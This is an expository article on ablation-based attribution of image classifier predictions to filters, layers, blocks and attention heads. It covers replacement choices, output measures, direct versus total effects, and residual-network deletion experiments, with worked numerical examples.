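# Attributing an image classifier's predictions to its layers, blocks and filters by ablation

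## Components of an image classifier and what it means to ablate one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the thousand used in the ImageNet competition, a standard test. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which carry out long sequences of simple arithmetic steps using numbers, called weights, that are learned from labelled pictures. A large network has many millions of weights, and inspecting them does not reveal which parts of the network produced a given prediction.

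To test what one part of a trained network contributes, a researcher can ablate it, which means switching it off, running the same picture through the network again and recording how the output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, treats ablation as the counterpart of lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of a behaviour after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved in that behaviour. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the technical use of the word to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who pointed out that even the builders of a system often cannot tell what each part contributes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), an early application to trained vision networks, found that some features of the data were concentrated in particular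 parts of a network, with enough duplication elsewhere to make the network fairly robust to damage.

The parts available for ablation depend on how the network is built. Three designs cover most of the work on image classifiers.

### A plain convolutional network

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which are a clear example of the oldest of these designs. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. The first layer passes a set of filters over the image. A filter is a small block of weights, here three pixels high and three wide. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results to get one number. The grid of these numbers is a channel, and its values are high wherever the image resembles the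 pattern in the filter's weights. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero.

A layer is a group of filters that all read the same input. VGG's first layer has 64 filters, so it turns three colour channels into 64 new ones, and each filter in the next layer reads all 64. At five points the network keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two square, which halves the height and width of the grid. By the end, the grid has shrunk from 224 positions a side to 7, and the number of channels has grown to 512. The 16-layer version has 13 convolutional layers, with 4,224 filters in total.

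Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last of them produces a thousand numbers, one per class. These are the logits: raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If s_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for beagle, fox and cat become probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities where they were, so only the differences between logits matter.

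### A residual network

In a plain network each layer reads only the output of the layer before it. Three layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and everything the last layer receives has passed through the first two. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that such networks get worse beyond a certain depth, even on their own training images. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added a shortcut around each block:

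output = input + block(input)

A block therefore computes a change, which the network adds to the block's unaltered input. After the last block, the network averages each channel over all positions, and a single fully connected layer computes the logits from these averages. The widely used 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has 16 blocks.

The consequences for ablation are easiest to see with the recursion written out, as Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, do. Let y₀ be the input to the first block and y₁, y₂, y₃ the outputs of three successive blocks. Then

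y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

In a residual network, each block adds one term to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The final representation is the sum after the last block. Deleting the second block means setting its output y₂ equal to its input y₁, so the third block receives the sum without the second block's term. A plain network has no skip connections, so deleting a layer breaks the only path from image to prediction.

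Each term depends on the ones before it. The third block reads y₂, which already contains what the first two blocks added, so removing an early block also changes what every later block computes. A smaller complication is that, where the grid changes size, the shortcut carries a linear projection of the input instead of an exact copy. Another is that He and colleagues' original design applies a ReLU after each addition, so the stream is not a pure sum. A later version moves the ReLU inside the block.

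### A vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped convolutional layers and applied the transformer, a design first developed for text, to images. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base model, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch came from. The network also places one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image.

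The sequence then passes through 12 layers, each with two steps. Writing x for the vectors that enter a layer:

a = x + attention(norm(x))

output = a + MLP(norm(a))

Here "norm" rescales each vector. Attention moves information between positions. For every position, it computes weights over all the positions and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. Each layer of the base model has 12 attention heads that do this in parallel, for 144 heads in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the existing vectors, so a vision transformer also has a residual stream, with 24 additions to it in the base model.

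Only the class token's final vector goes to the classification head, which produces the logits. A computation at a patch position can therefore affect the prediction only if an attention head carries its result to the class token. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) describes the later layers as mainly consolidating information in that token.

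### The component counterfactual and the single-removal score

A component is whichever part of the classifier a researcher chooses as the unit of study, such as a filter, layer, residual block or attention head. This choice determines how many components get a score. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) treat each convolutional filter of a ResNet-50 as a component, which gives 22,720 components. For a vision transformer, they use each row of the weight matrices instead, which gives 82,944.

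Ablating a component means overriding its weights or output in the trained network, without retraining. One common method is to set a filter's weights to zero, which makes its channel hold the same constant at every position for every image. Alternatives include replacing a component's output with an average or with its output on a different image. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation does not strictly remove a component. Later layers still receive an input from it, which may be unlike anything that occurred in training.

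Let z be an image with its correct label, and let C′ be a set of components. Shah and colleagues define the component counterfactual f(z, C′) as the network's output on z after ablating every component in C′, so f(z, ∅) is the output of the intact network. The output has to be a single number, and they mostly use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A positive margin means that the prediction is right.

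The simplest score for a component c compares two counterfactuals:

single-removal score of c = f(z, ∅) − f(z, {c})

A positive score means that the output fell when c was removed, so c supported the correct class on this image, while a negative score means that c worked against it. Many papers call this score the leave-one-out effect, and some subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Shah and colleagues' formula uses the reversed order, but in their fitted attributions a positive number marks a supporting component.

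Take an invented network with three components, a, b and c, and the beagle picture from above.

| Ablated set | Beagle logit | Fox logit | Cat logit | Margin | Single-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| {a} | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| {b} | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| {c} | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Component a strongly supported the correct class. Its score exceeds the intact margin of 2.0, which is the condition for an ablation to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the network answers "fox" without it. Component b favoured the fox, so the margin improves when it is ablated. Ablating component c lowers the beagle and fox logits by one point each. Its score is zero even though it affects both logits, because a score measures only the effect on the output the researcher chose, which here is the gap between them.

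A component's effect also depends on the image. Component b works against the correct class in the table but might support it on a picture of a fox, and an average over thousands of pictures can hide both effects. The table also covers only four of the eight possible subsets of the three components. The definition doesn't guarantee that ablating a and b together would lower the margin by 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. Nobody can try every subset of 22,720 filters, so later methods fit their scores to a random sample of joint ablations.

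### Heat maps over pixels

A familiar way to explain an image classifier's prediction is a heat map laid over the picture, which attributes the prediction to parts of the input. In occlusion, one of the earliest of these methods, a researcher covers part of the image with a grey square, records the change in the output and repeats this across the picture. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this approach feature attribution and compare it with component attribution, which scores parts of the network instead. They argue that the two share most of their techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Ablation is a perturbation method like occlusion, but it alters the network and keeps the image fixed.

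Heat maps and component scores therefore give different information. A heat map may show that the beagle prediction depended on the region around the ears, but not which filters used that region. A component score may pick out one filter among thousands without indicating where in the picture it responded, or to what. Newcomers can mistake Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, for a component method because it uses the channels of a convolutional layer inside the network, but its result is still a map over the picture.

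Zhang and colleagues also describe data attribution, which scores training examples. In that field, "leave-one-out" instead means dropping one example from the training set and retraining the network.

### Ablation studies in engineering papers

The word "ablation" is another source of confusion. Most machine-learning papers that propose a new method include an "ablation study", in which researchers remove or change parts of the method to show that each one contributes. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of the submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned ablations. In the 83 papers whose ablations it catalogued, 59 per cent of the ablations modified a component of the method and 41 per cent removed one.

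Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers usually ablate a component before training, then train the altered network and compare results. Kaiming He and colleagues tested shortcuts this way, training 34-layer networks from scratch with and without them. The error rates on ImageNet were 25.03 per cent with shortcuts and 28.54 per cent without. At 18 layers they were almost the same, at 27.88 per cent with shortcuts and 27.94 per cent without. These results are good evidence about whether to build deep networks with shortcuts, but they do not measure any particular block's contribution to any particular prediction, because the two networks have different weights throughout.

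The two procedures can rank the same parts differently. Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, a transformer that locates and labels objects in a picture. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder produces the detections. DETR's designers had found that a version without any encoder blocks had 3.9 percentage points lower average precision, while reading the predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2 points. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the trained network to be most sensitive to damage in the decoder's attention layers and least sensitive to damage in the encoder's. They then zeroed a random half of the weights that feed each kind of attention layer, repeating this for 100 random draws. Damaging the encoder's attention did the most harm, lowering a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects by 39 points and a measure of correct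 labelling by 29 points. Damaging the attention through which the decoder reads the encoder's output reduced box fit by 26 points, and damaging the decoder's other attention layers had almost no effect.

The sizes of these losses are not directly comparable, because both the measures and the interventions differ. But the change in order is what one would expect if retraining lets the remaining layers compensate for a missing encoder. When the encoder is removed from the finished network, they cannot compensate, because the decoder's weights are already fitted to the features the encoder supplied during training.

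## Choosing what to remove, what to put in its place and what to measure

Every ablation score depends on which unit researchers remove, what they put in its place and which number they compute from the output. Kousar and Zia (2026) point out in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that papers often leave the replacement and the measure implicit.

### From weight rows to whole blocks

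Large units take little time to study because there are few of them. Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to run 50,000 ImageNet images through MambaVision-T, a classifier that combines attention with Mamba, another kind of sequence layer. If a ResNet-50 ran at the same speed, ablating each of its 16 blocks in turn would take about half an hour, and doing the same for its 22,720 filters would take about a month.

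Ablating smaller units locates an effect more precisely. A block's score combines the effects of everything in the block, so it can be close to zero when some filters support the beagle and others support the fox. A single filter can also score close to zero if other filters do the same thing.

The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five language models on six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and listed the top 10 per cent, then kept the units that appeared in at least half of the lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as units, and once with single MLP neurons, the individual values in an MLP's hidden layer.

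With heads and MLPs, a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's list came from the common set. But the sets were not specific to their tasks, since zeroing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's set. With neurons, the median overlap was 3.9 per cent, but zeroing a task's own set lowered its accuracy far more than zeroing another's. A second scoring method gave the same pattern, with a somewhat larger gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs. These figures come from language models and may not carry over to image classifiers, but they suggest caution about a high score for a large block, which may mean only that the network needs that block for every picture.

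### Overriding weights or outputs

A researcher can override either a unit's weights or its output. Changing the weights is simple and applies the same change to every image and position. Overriding the output lets the researcher use a different replacement for each image, which resampling requires.

Zeroing a filter's weights is not the same as zeroing its channel. In a ResNet, a step called batch normalisation follows each convolution. It takes the filter's result v, subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift b:

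output = g × (v − m) / s + b

With the weights at zero, v is 0 everywhere and the output is b − g × m / s. If m = −2, s = 1, g = 1 and b = 0.5, the channel's usual average at this point is 0.5, but after the ablation the later layers receive 2.5 at every position, five times the usual average. Zeroing the channel after normalisation would have given them 0.

Attention heads can be ablated in even more ways. A head's query and key matrices together determine how much attention each position gets, its value matrix produces the values that it averages, and its output matrix writes the result back. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of language and vision-language models, ablates a head by multiplying its weight matrices by a very small number. Scaling down the value or output matrix reduces the head's output to nearly zero. Scaling down only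 the query or key matrix makes its attention almost uniform, so the head still writes an average over all positions.

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablates heads in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, by scaling down their attention weights on image patches. It leaves the weight on the class token unchanged, so a head can still pass on the class token's information. Papers describe all of these procedures as ablating a head, but the procedures remove different things.

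### Layers and blocks that cannot be bypassed

A residual block can be removed without changing the rest of the network or choosing a replacement value, as Tian (2026) points out in *Beyond receptive fields* for networks that label sequences. Removing the block amounts to zero ablation of its term in the residual stream.

A plain network such as VGG has no shortcuts around its layers. If a researcher sets a whole layer's output to zero or to its mean, nothing after that layer depends on the image, so the logits are the same for every image. Resampling the whole layer from another image produces that other image's logits. This would happen whichever layer was replaced, so the results cannot be used to rank the layers.

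Passing the layer's input straight to the next layer also fails. Many layers change the number of channels, for example from 64 to 128, so the next layer's filters would not fit the input. Even when both numbers are 512, different filters produce the seventh input channel and the seventh output channel, and the next layer's weights suit only the output channel. Ablating only some of the layer's filters avoids the problem, because the others still carry information about the picture.

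A milder version of this problem occurs in residual networks where the grid changes size. One block of ResNet-50 receives 256 channels on a 56-by-56 grid and returns 512 channels on a 28-by-28 grid. If the block were removed, the next one would receive an input of the wrong shape. A researcher can still zero the main branch and keep the projection in the shortcut, which converts the input to the right shape, but the score then covers only the main branch. Four of ResNet-50's 16 blocks have such a projection.

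Every layer of a standard vision transformer outputs the same shape it receives, so a researcher can bypass any of them. Some newer designs, including MambaVision and the Swin transformer, reduce the grid in stages as a ResNet does, and the layers that reduce it cannot be bypassed in the same way. Kousar and Zia avoid this problem by replacing only the output of each attention or Mamba module and leaving the residual path, the normalisation and the MLP untouched.

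### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 10, 11 and 12 on three images. The table shows how much four common replacements take away from each output. The last column is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared change.

| Replacement | Value put in | Amount removed | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10, 11, 12 | 11.03 |
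| Scaling by one half | 5, 5.5, 6 | 5, 5.5, 6 | 5.52 |
| Mean | 11 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.82 |
| Resample | 10, 11 or 12, at random | between −2 and 2 | 1.15 |

On the last image, zero ablation removes 12 and mean ablation removes 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, explains the gap by splitting an output into its average over reference inputs and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Here, later layers receive the average of 11 on every image. They may depend on it as they would on any constant in the network, but it does not help to tell one image from another.

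Resampling also keeps the average, but it swaps one deviation for another. Let x be the output on the image under study, x′ the output on an image drawn at random, μ the mean and σ² the variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. Mean ablation changes the output by μ − x, and the average square of this is σ². Resampling changes it by

x′ − x = (x′ − μ) − (x − μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squared deviations, each σ² on average, and a cross term that averages to zero because the two images are independent. The total is 2σ², so the root mean square difference is √2 × σ, or about 1.41 times that of mean ablation. In the example, σ² is 2/3, and the squared difference over the nine possible pairs of images averages 4/3, which equals 2σ². For an output with many numbers, the same argument works with squared lengths in place of squares.

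The ratio of √2 assumes that both methods use the same average. Kousar and Zia take each channel's mean over all images and positions, so their mean ablation also erases any spatial pattern that a channel has in every image. Resampling from the same position in another image keeps that pattern, so the ratio falls below √2, and can fall below one if the fixed pattern is stronger than the variation between images.

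Zero ablation is popular because it needs no reference images. It is also the right test for someone who plans to delete the component. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show its weakness in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They ablated tokens, the vectors a transformer carries for each position, rather than layers. Some vision transformers have a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and that the network can use to store global information.

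In the small version of DINOv3, zeroing the registers after every layer cut classification accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent when Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers with their average values, and 62.0 per cent when they used matched random noise or registers from other images. This suggests that the classifier doesn't need the registers' image-specific values, but the evidence from DINOv3 is weak because these replacements barely changed the network's patch features. An older model, DINOv2 with registers, provides stronger evidence, because the features changed more and accuracy still stayed within about a point. Replacing the class token with its average was as damaging as zeroing it, and left accuracy at 0.1 per cent, which is chance for a thousand classes, because what the class token holds is specific to the image.

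Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with means, a difference within the variation between runs. Mean ablation can also be too weak to be useful. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

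Mean ablation needs a reference set, and the average changes if those images differ from the ones under study. The size of the set seems to matter less. Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000 images, and accuracy moved by at most 0.1 points. Resampling has the advantage of using outputs the component really produces, but the score then depends on which image is drawn. Kousar and Zia repeat the resampling with three random draws for each block.

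Scaling down is the mildest form of zero ablation. If the network's output were linear in the component, halving the component would produce exactly half the score that zeroing does. Shah and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In this network, attributions fitted to halved filters were very similar to those fitted to zeroed filters, and they also predicted the effects of zeroing.

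### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a model could perform without the information in a component. They require the replacement to be independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this condition, but scaling down does not, because a halved output still carries the same information as the original.

Replacing a component's output can degrade predictions in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the image, while spoofing inserts false information that makes the network process the image as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell a beagle from a fox. Without that component's information, it should give each a probability of 50 per cent. Replacing the component's output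 with its output for a fox picture instead makes the network classify the beagle as a fox with certainty. Li and Janson argue that only deletion measures what the component contributed.

Their solution is to use the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the intact model's output

There is no formula for a*, so it is approximated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other input-independent replacement has a lower expected loss than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better than the best constant. Resampling draws a random value independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

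The improvement was large in a test on GPT-2-small, a language model. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Averaged over heads and MLPs, the loss was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the additional loss under the other methods to spoofing. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. An ordinary photograph has no nearly identical counterpart to supply a replacement, so a method that doesn't need one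 is attractive for image classifiers.

Optimal constants have drawbacks. They are guaranteed to minimise only the average loss over a set of inputs, so another constant may do less damage on any single image. Each component also needs its own round of optimisation. The best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated, and Li and Janson found it impractical to refit the constants for every candidate set in a search. A method that ablates thousands of random sets would have the same difficulty. Optimal constants also don't eliminate spoofing, since any value a component takes may convey information to later layers.

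### Activations outside their usual range

Ablating a component may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. If the component's output is always between 10 and 12, replacing it with zero puts it well outside that range. Even replacing it with the mean, 11, can create an unfamiliar combination if the other components have the outputs that normally occur when this one is 12.

Li and Janson point out that this is almost unavoidable, because the values inside a network largely determine one another. A missing neuron's value can often be predicted nearly exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so practically any replacement clashes with them. The clash matters if it changes the later computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless shifts, in directions that later layers ignore, from shifts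 that activate pathways the network does not normally use. It offers no general method for telling them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up that problem and explains that it is hard because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there is nothing to check a method against.

One way around this is to train the network with random components set to zero, a technique called dropout, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as "no information". Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain, and that it favours spreading each computation over many components, which makes the network's behaviour harder to locate. For networks that aren't retrained, Kousar and Zia's size-matched nulls help show how much of the damage any disturbance would have caused, because they perturb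 the same place by the same amount without the component's content.

### Direct and total effects

A component in a residual network affects the prediction directly, through its own term in the final sum, and indirectly, through later components whose input includes its output. For example, suppose a network has two residual blocks and every quantity is a single number. The stream starts at 1, the first block adds 2, and the second block adds half of its input. The second block therefore receives 3 and adds 1.5, which gives a final value of 4.5. The direct effect of zeroing the first block is the change when the second block's output is held at 1.5. The final value falls by 2, to 2.5. The total effect is the change when the second block is run again on its new input. It then receives 1 and adds 0.5, so the final value falls by 3, to 1.5.

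The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If the second block adds 4 minus whatever it receives, the intact sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Without the first block, the sum is 1 + 0 + 3, which is also 4. The direct effect is still 2, but the total effect is zero because the second block makes up the whole loss, which researchers call self-repair.

The component counterfactual measures the total effect, since the network recomputes everything after the ablated part, as it would if someone really removed the component. The direct effect measures only what the component itself adds to the output. It takes little compute, because a researcher can work out the direct effects of all components from the stored outputs of one ordinary run. In a vision transformer, this requires deciding how to treat the last normalisation step, which rescales the sum of the components' outputs and so changes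 slightly when any of them does.

Li and Janson describe the general case as a graph, in which an ablation can replace a component's output everywhere it is used or along a single connection. The direct effect is the effect of replacing it only along the connection to the final output. Their graph of GPT-2-small has 156 heads and MLPs and 32,491 connections, 157 of which lead to the final output.

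### Ablation and retraining

Tian compared ablation with retraining under tighter control than the DETR experiments did, although the task did not involve images. The networks were stacks of residual blocks that labeled each position along a stretch of chromosome by which of two populations it came from. Each additional block let the network use information from further along the sequence.

On simulated chromosomes, removing the long-range blocks from the trained network reduced accuracy by 35.1 percentage points. Networks trained from the start without those blocks were 4.2 points less accurate than the full network, so the loss measured by ablation was 8.3 times as large. On real human sequences, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

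Tian traces the gap to normalisation. These networks rescaled their values using averages over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of all the others. Each block contained normalisation layers, so removing the block also removed part of that summary. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. When Tian changed only the normalisation, so that it no longer averaged over the sequence, the ratio fell to between 1.1 and 1.3. The exact figures are less certain than the contrast, because each condition had three training runs and the largest ratios have small denominators.

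A typical ResNet or vision transformer is unlikely to show the eightfold gap. ResNets typically use batch normalisation, which relies on stored constants after training, and Tian's networks with it had a ratio of 1.3. Vision transformers normalise each position separately, so their normalisation doesn't carry information between positions either. But in these networks too, an ablation attributes to a component everything that is lost with it, including things the network could have obtained elsewhere. The result is therefore a fair account of the trained network but a poor guide to whether a designer should include the component.

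### The output measure

Common measures include the correct-class margin, the logarithm of the correct class's probability, accuracy, and the rank of the correct class among all the logits. Kousar and Zia count the rank from zero, so a right answer has rank 0. They also use KL divergence, which compares the intact probabilities p with the ablated probabilities q over all classes:

KL = Σ_k p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

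It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The table gives these measures for three more invented ablations on the beagle picture, with the logits in the order beagle, fox, cat.

| Logits after ablation | Beagle logit | Margin | Beagle probability | KL divergence | Rank | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 (intact) | 5 | 2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0 | yes |
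| 5, 1, 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0 | yes |
| 5, 6, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1 | no |

In the second row, the ablation has halved every logit. The beagle's probability drops from 0.87 to 0.67 and the margin from 2 to 1, so the component mattered by either measure. Accuracy and rank are unchanged because the classes are still in the same order. Kousar and Zia use rank because it responds to changes in the evidence for one class over another, but not to an overall loss of confidence.

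Kousar and Zia got different results from log-probability and rank. In MambaVision, the damage to the log-probability of the correct class differed slightly between the real ablations and the size-matched nulls, by up to about 0.1. When they measured damage by rank, the nulls reproduced almost all of the real ablations' damage. They conclude that the differences in log-probability were shifts in confidence. In another experiment, they froze the part of the Mamba layers that adapts to each input, and the model made more errors while becoming more confident, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested an improvement.

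The third row of the table swaps the fox and the cat. Only KL divergence changes, because every other measure depends only on the beagle's own logit or probability, or on its lead over the strongest rival, whichever class that is. In the last row the fox overtakes the beagle, but the beagle's logit stays at 5. A single logit is therefore a poor measure when classes compete, though it suits tasks where several labels can be true at once. Shah and colleagues used the logit for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and their attributions predicted the effects of ablations with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7.

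Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but for a single image it shows only whether the answer changes. It also requires a lot of data, because the effects can be small. Ablating a block in MambaVision-T lowers accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, a net loss of about 170 correct predictions out of 50,000 images.

The margin and the log-probability both give a graded measure for one image, but on different scales. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 10 to 8 lowers the log-probability by about 0.0003, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 1. Log-probability therefore gives tiny scores to every component on images the network classifies confidently. The margin, which Shah and colleagues usually use, does not have this problem.

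A researcher also has to decide whether to compare the ablated network with the correct labels or with the intact network's own predictions. Li and Janson prefer the network's own predictions because the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. They give the example of a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. A comparison with the labels would show no contribution from the part that adds the noise, even though it affects the predictions. If KL divergence is used to compare the predictions, a component that supported the beagle and one that opposed it both get positive scores, so a signed measure such as the margin is needed to distinguish them.

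## Removing filters, layers and blocks from convolutional networks

To compute single-removal scores, a researcher runs the intact network on test images and stores the outputs, then ablates one component and runs the same images again. They restore that component before ablating the next, so n components take n + 1 passes through the images. Averaging a component's scores over all the images gives its effect on the network as a whole, and averaging over one class gives its effect on that class.

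Most of the classic experiments, from 2016 to 2020, reported only averages, usually accuracy or the error rate (the percentage of images the network gets wrong). They show how much a network depends on its parts in general, and some also show how this dependence differs between classes, but they don't explain individual predictions.

### Deleting a layer from VGG and a block from a ResNet

In 2016, Veit and colleagues compared a plain network, a 15-layer VGG, with a 110-layer residual network of 54 blocks on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that the input to any deleted layer would fit the next one. To delete a block from the residual network, they removed its main branch and kept the shortcut, including any projection. They used standard training and did nothing to prepare the network for deletions.

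Deleting any layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, an error rate of about 90 per cent for ten classes, so this result doesn't rank the layers. The full residual network had an error rate of 6.10 per cent, and deleting most of its blocks made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, where the grid shrinks. Deleting any of these raised the error rate modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results, although its downsampling blocks tended to matter more.

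The peaks probably occur because new channels appear where the grid shrinks. A stage is a run of blocks with the same grid size, and the number of channels usually doubles from one stage to the next. *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training* (2025) tracked accuracy from block to block through a ResNet and found that it improved noticeably at the start of each stage, which the paper attributes to the extra filters. The first block of a stage has to fill the new channels, and without its main branch they contain only what the projection supplies.

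### Deleting and reordering several blocks

Veit and colleagues also deleted random sets of blocks. The error rate rose smoothly as they deleted more, reaching around 20 per cent after 10 of the 54 blocks, and the damage was severe after 20. They describe the loss up to 10 blocks as slight, but 20 per cent is more than three times the intact network's error rate, so the blocks that seem unnecessary when deleted individually clearly can't all be deleted together without harm.

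In another experiment, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, excluding downsampling blocks and pairs whose shapes did not match. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two orderings that is 1 when the orderings are identical and falls as more pairs are out of order. The error rate again rose smoothly with the disorder, even though some blocks received inputs from blocks that originally came after them.

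Stochastic depth is a training method that skips a random selection of blocks for each batch of images. A network trained this way was only slightly more resilient to the deletion of single blocks than the ordinarily trained network, mainly at the downsampling blocks, so ordinary training had already produced most of the resilience.

### The expansion into paths

To explain these results, Veit and colleagues rewrote the residual network as a collection of paths. For three blocks, substituting each block's input into the next gives

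y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each block of a residual network, the signal can go through the main branch or take the shortcut. Three blocks therefore give 2³ = 8 paths. Each path can be labeled with three digits, where 1 means entering a block and 0 means skipping it. Deleting the second block removes the paths 010, 011, 110 and 111 and leaves 000, 001, 100 and 101. In general, n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting any one block leaves half of them, 2ⁿ⁻¹. A VGG network has only one path.

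Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths through a residual network do not depend strongly on one another and that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble loses little accuracy when one member is removed, and the loss grows smoothly as more are removed. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that a residual network is not strictly an ensemble.

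The count of paths is correct, but the paths are not separate functions. The equation above has four terms, not eight. It would split into eight only if the blocks were linear, so that each block multiplied its input by a fixed matrix A:

y₃ = y₀ + A₁y₀ + A₂y₀ + A₃y₀ + A₂A₁y₀ + A₃A₁y₀ + A₃A₂y₀ + A₃A₂A₁y₀

Deleting the second block would then remove exactly the four terms that contain A₂ and leave the others unchanged. Real blocks contain ReLUs, which prevent this split. Suppose the second block subtracts 2 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. If y₀ = 1 and the first block adds 2, the second block receives 3 and outputs 1. Given the 1 and the 2 separately, it would output 0 for each. Its output of 1 therefore can't be divided between the path that skips the first block and the path that goes through it.

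Deleting the second block also changes what the surviving paths compute, because the third block's term becomes f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

The number of surviving paths also predicts the damage poorly. Deleting any one block removes half the paths, yet deleting a downsampling block does more damage than deleting other blocks. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (Veit and colleagues write one in a million, apparently by mistake), but the network still classifies about 80 per cent of the images correctly.

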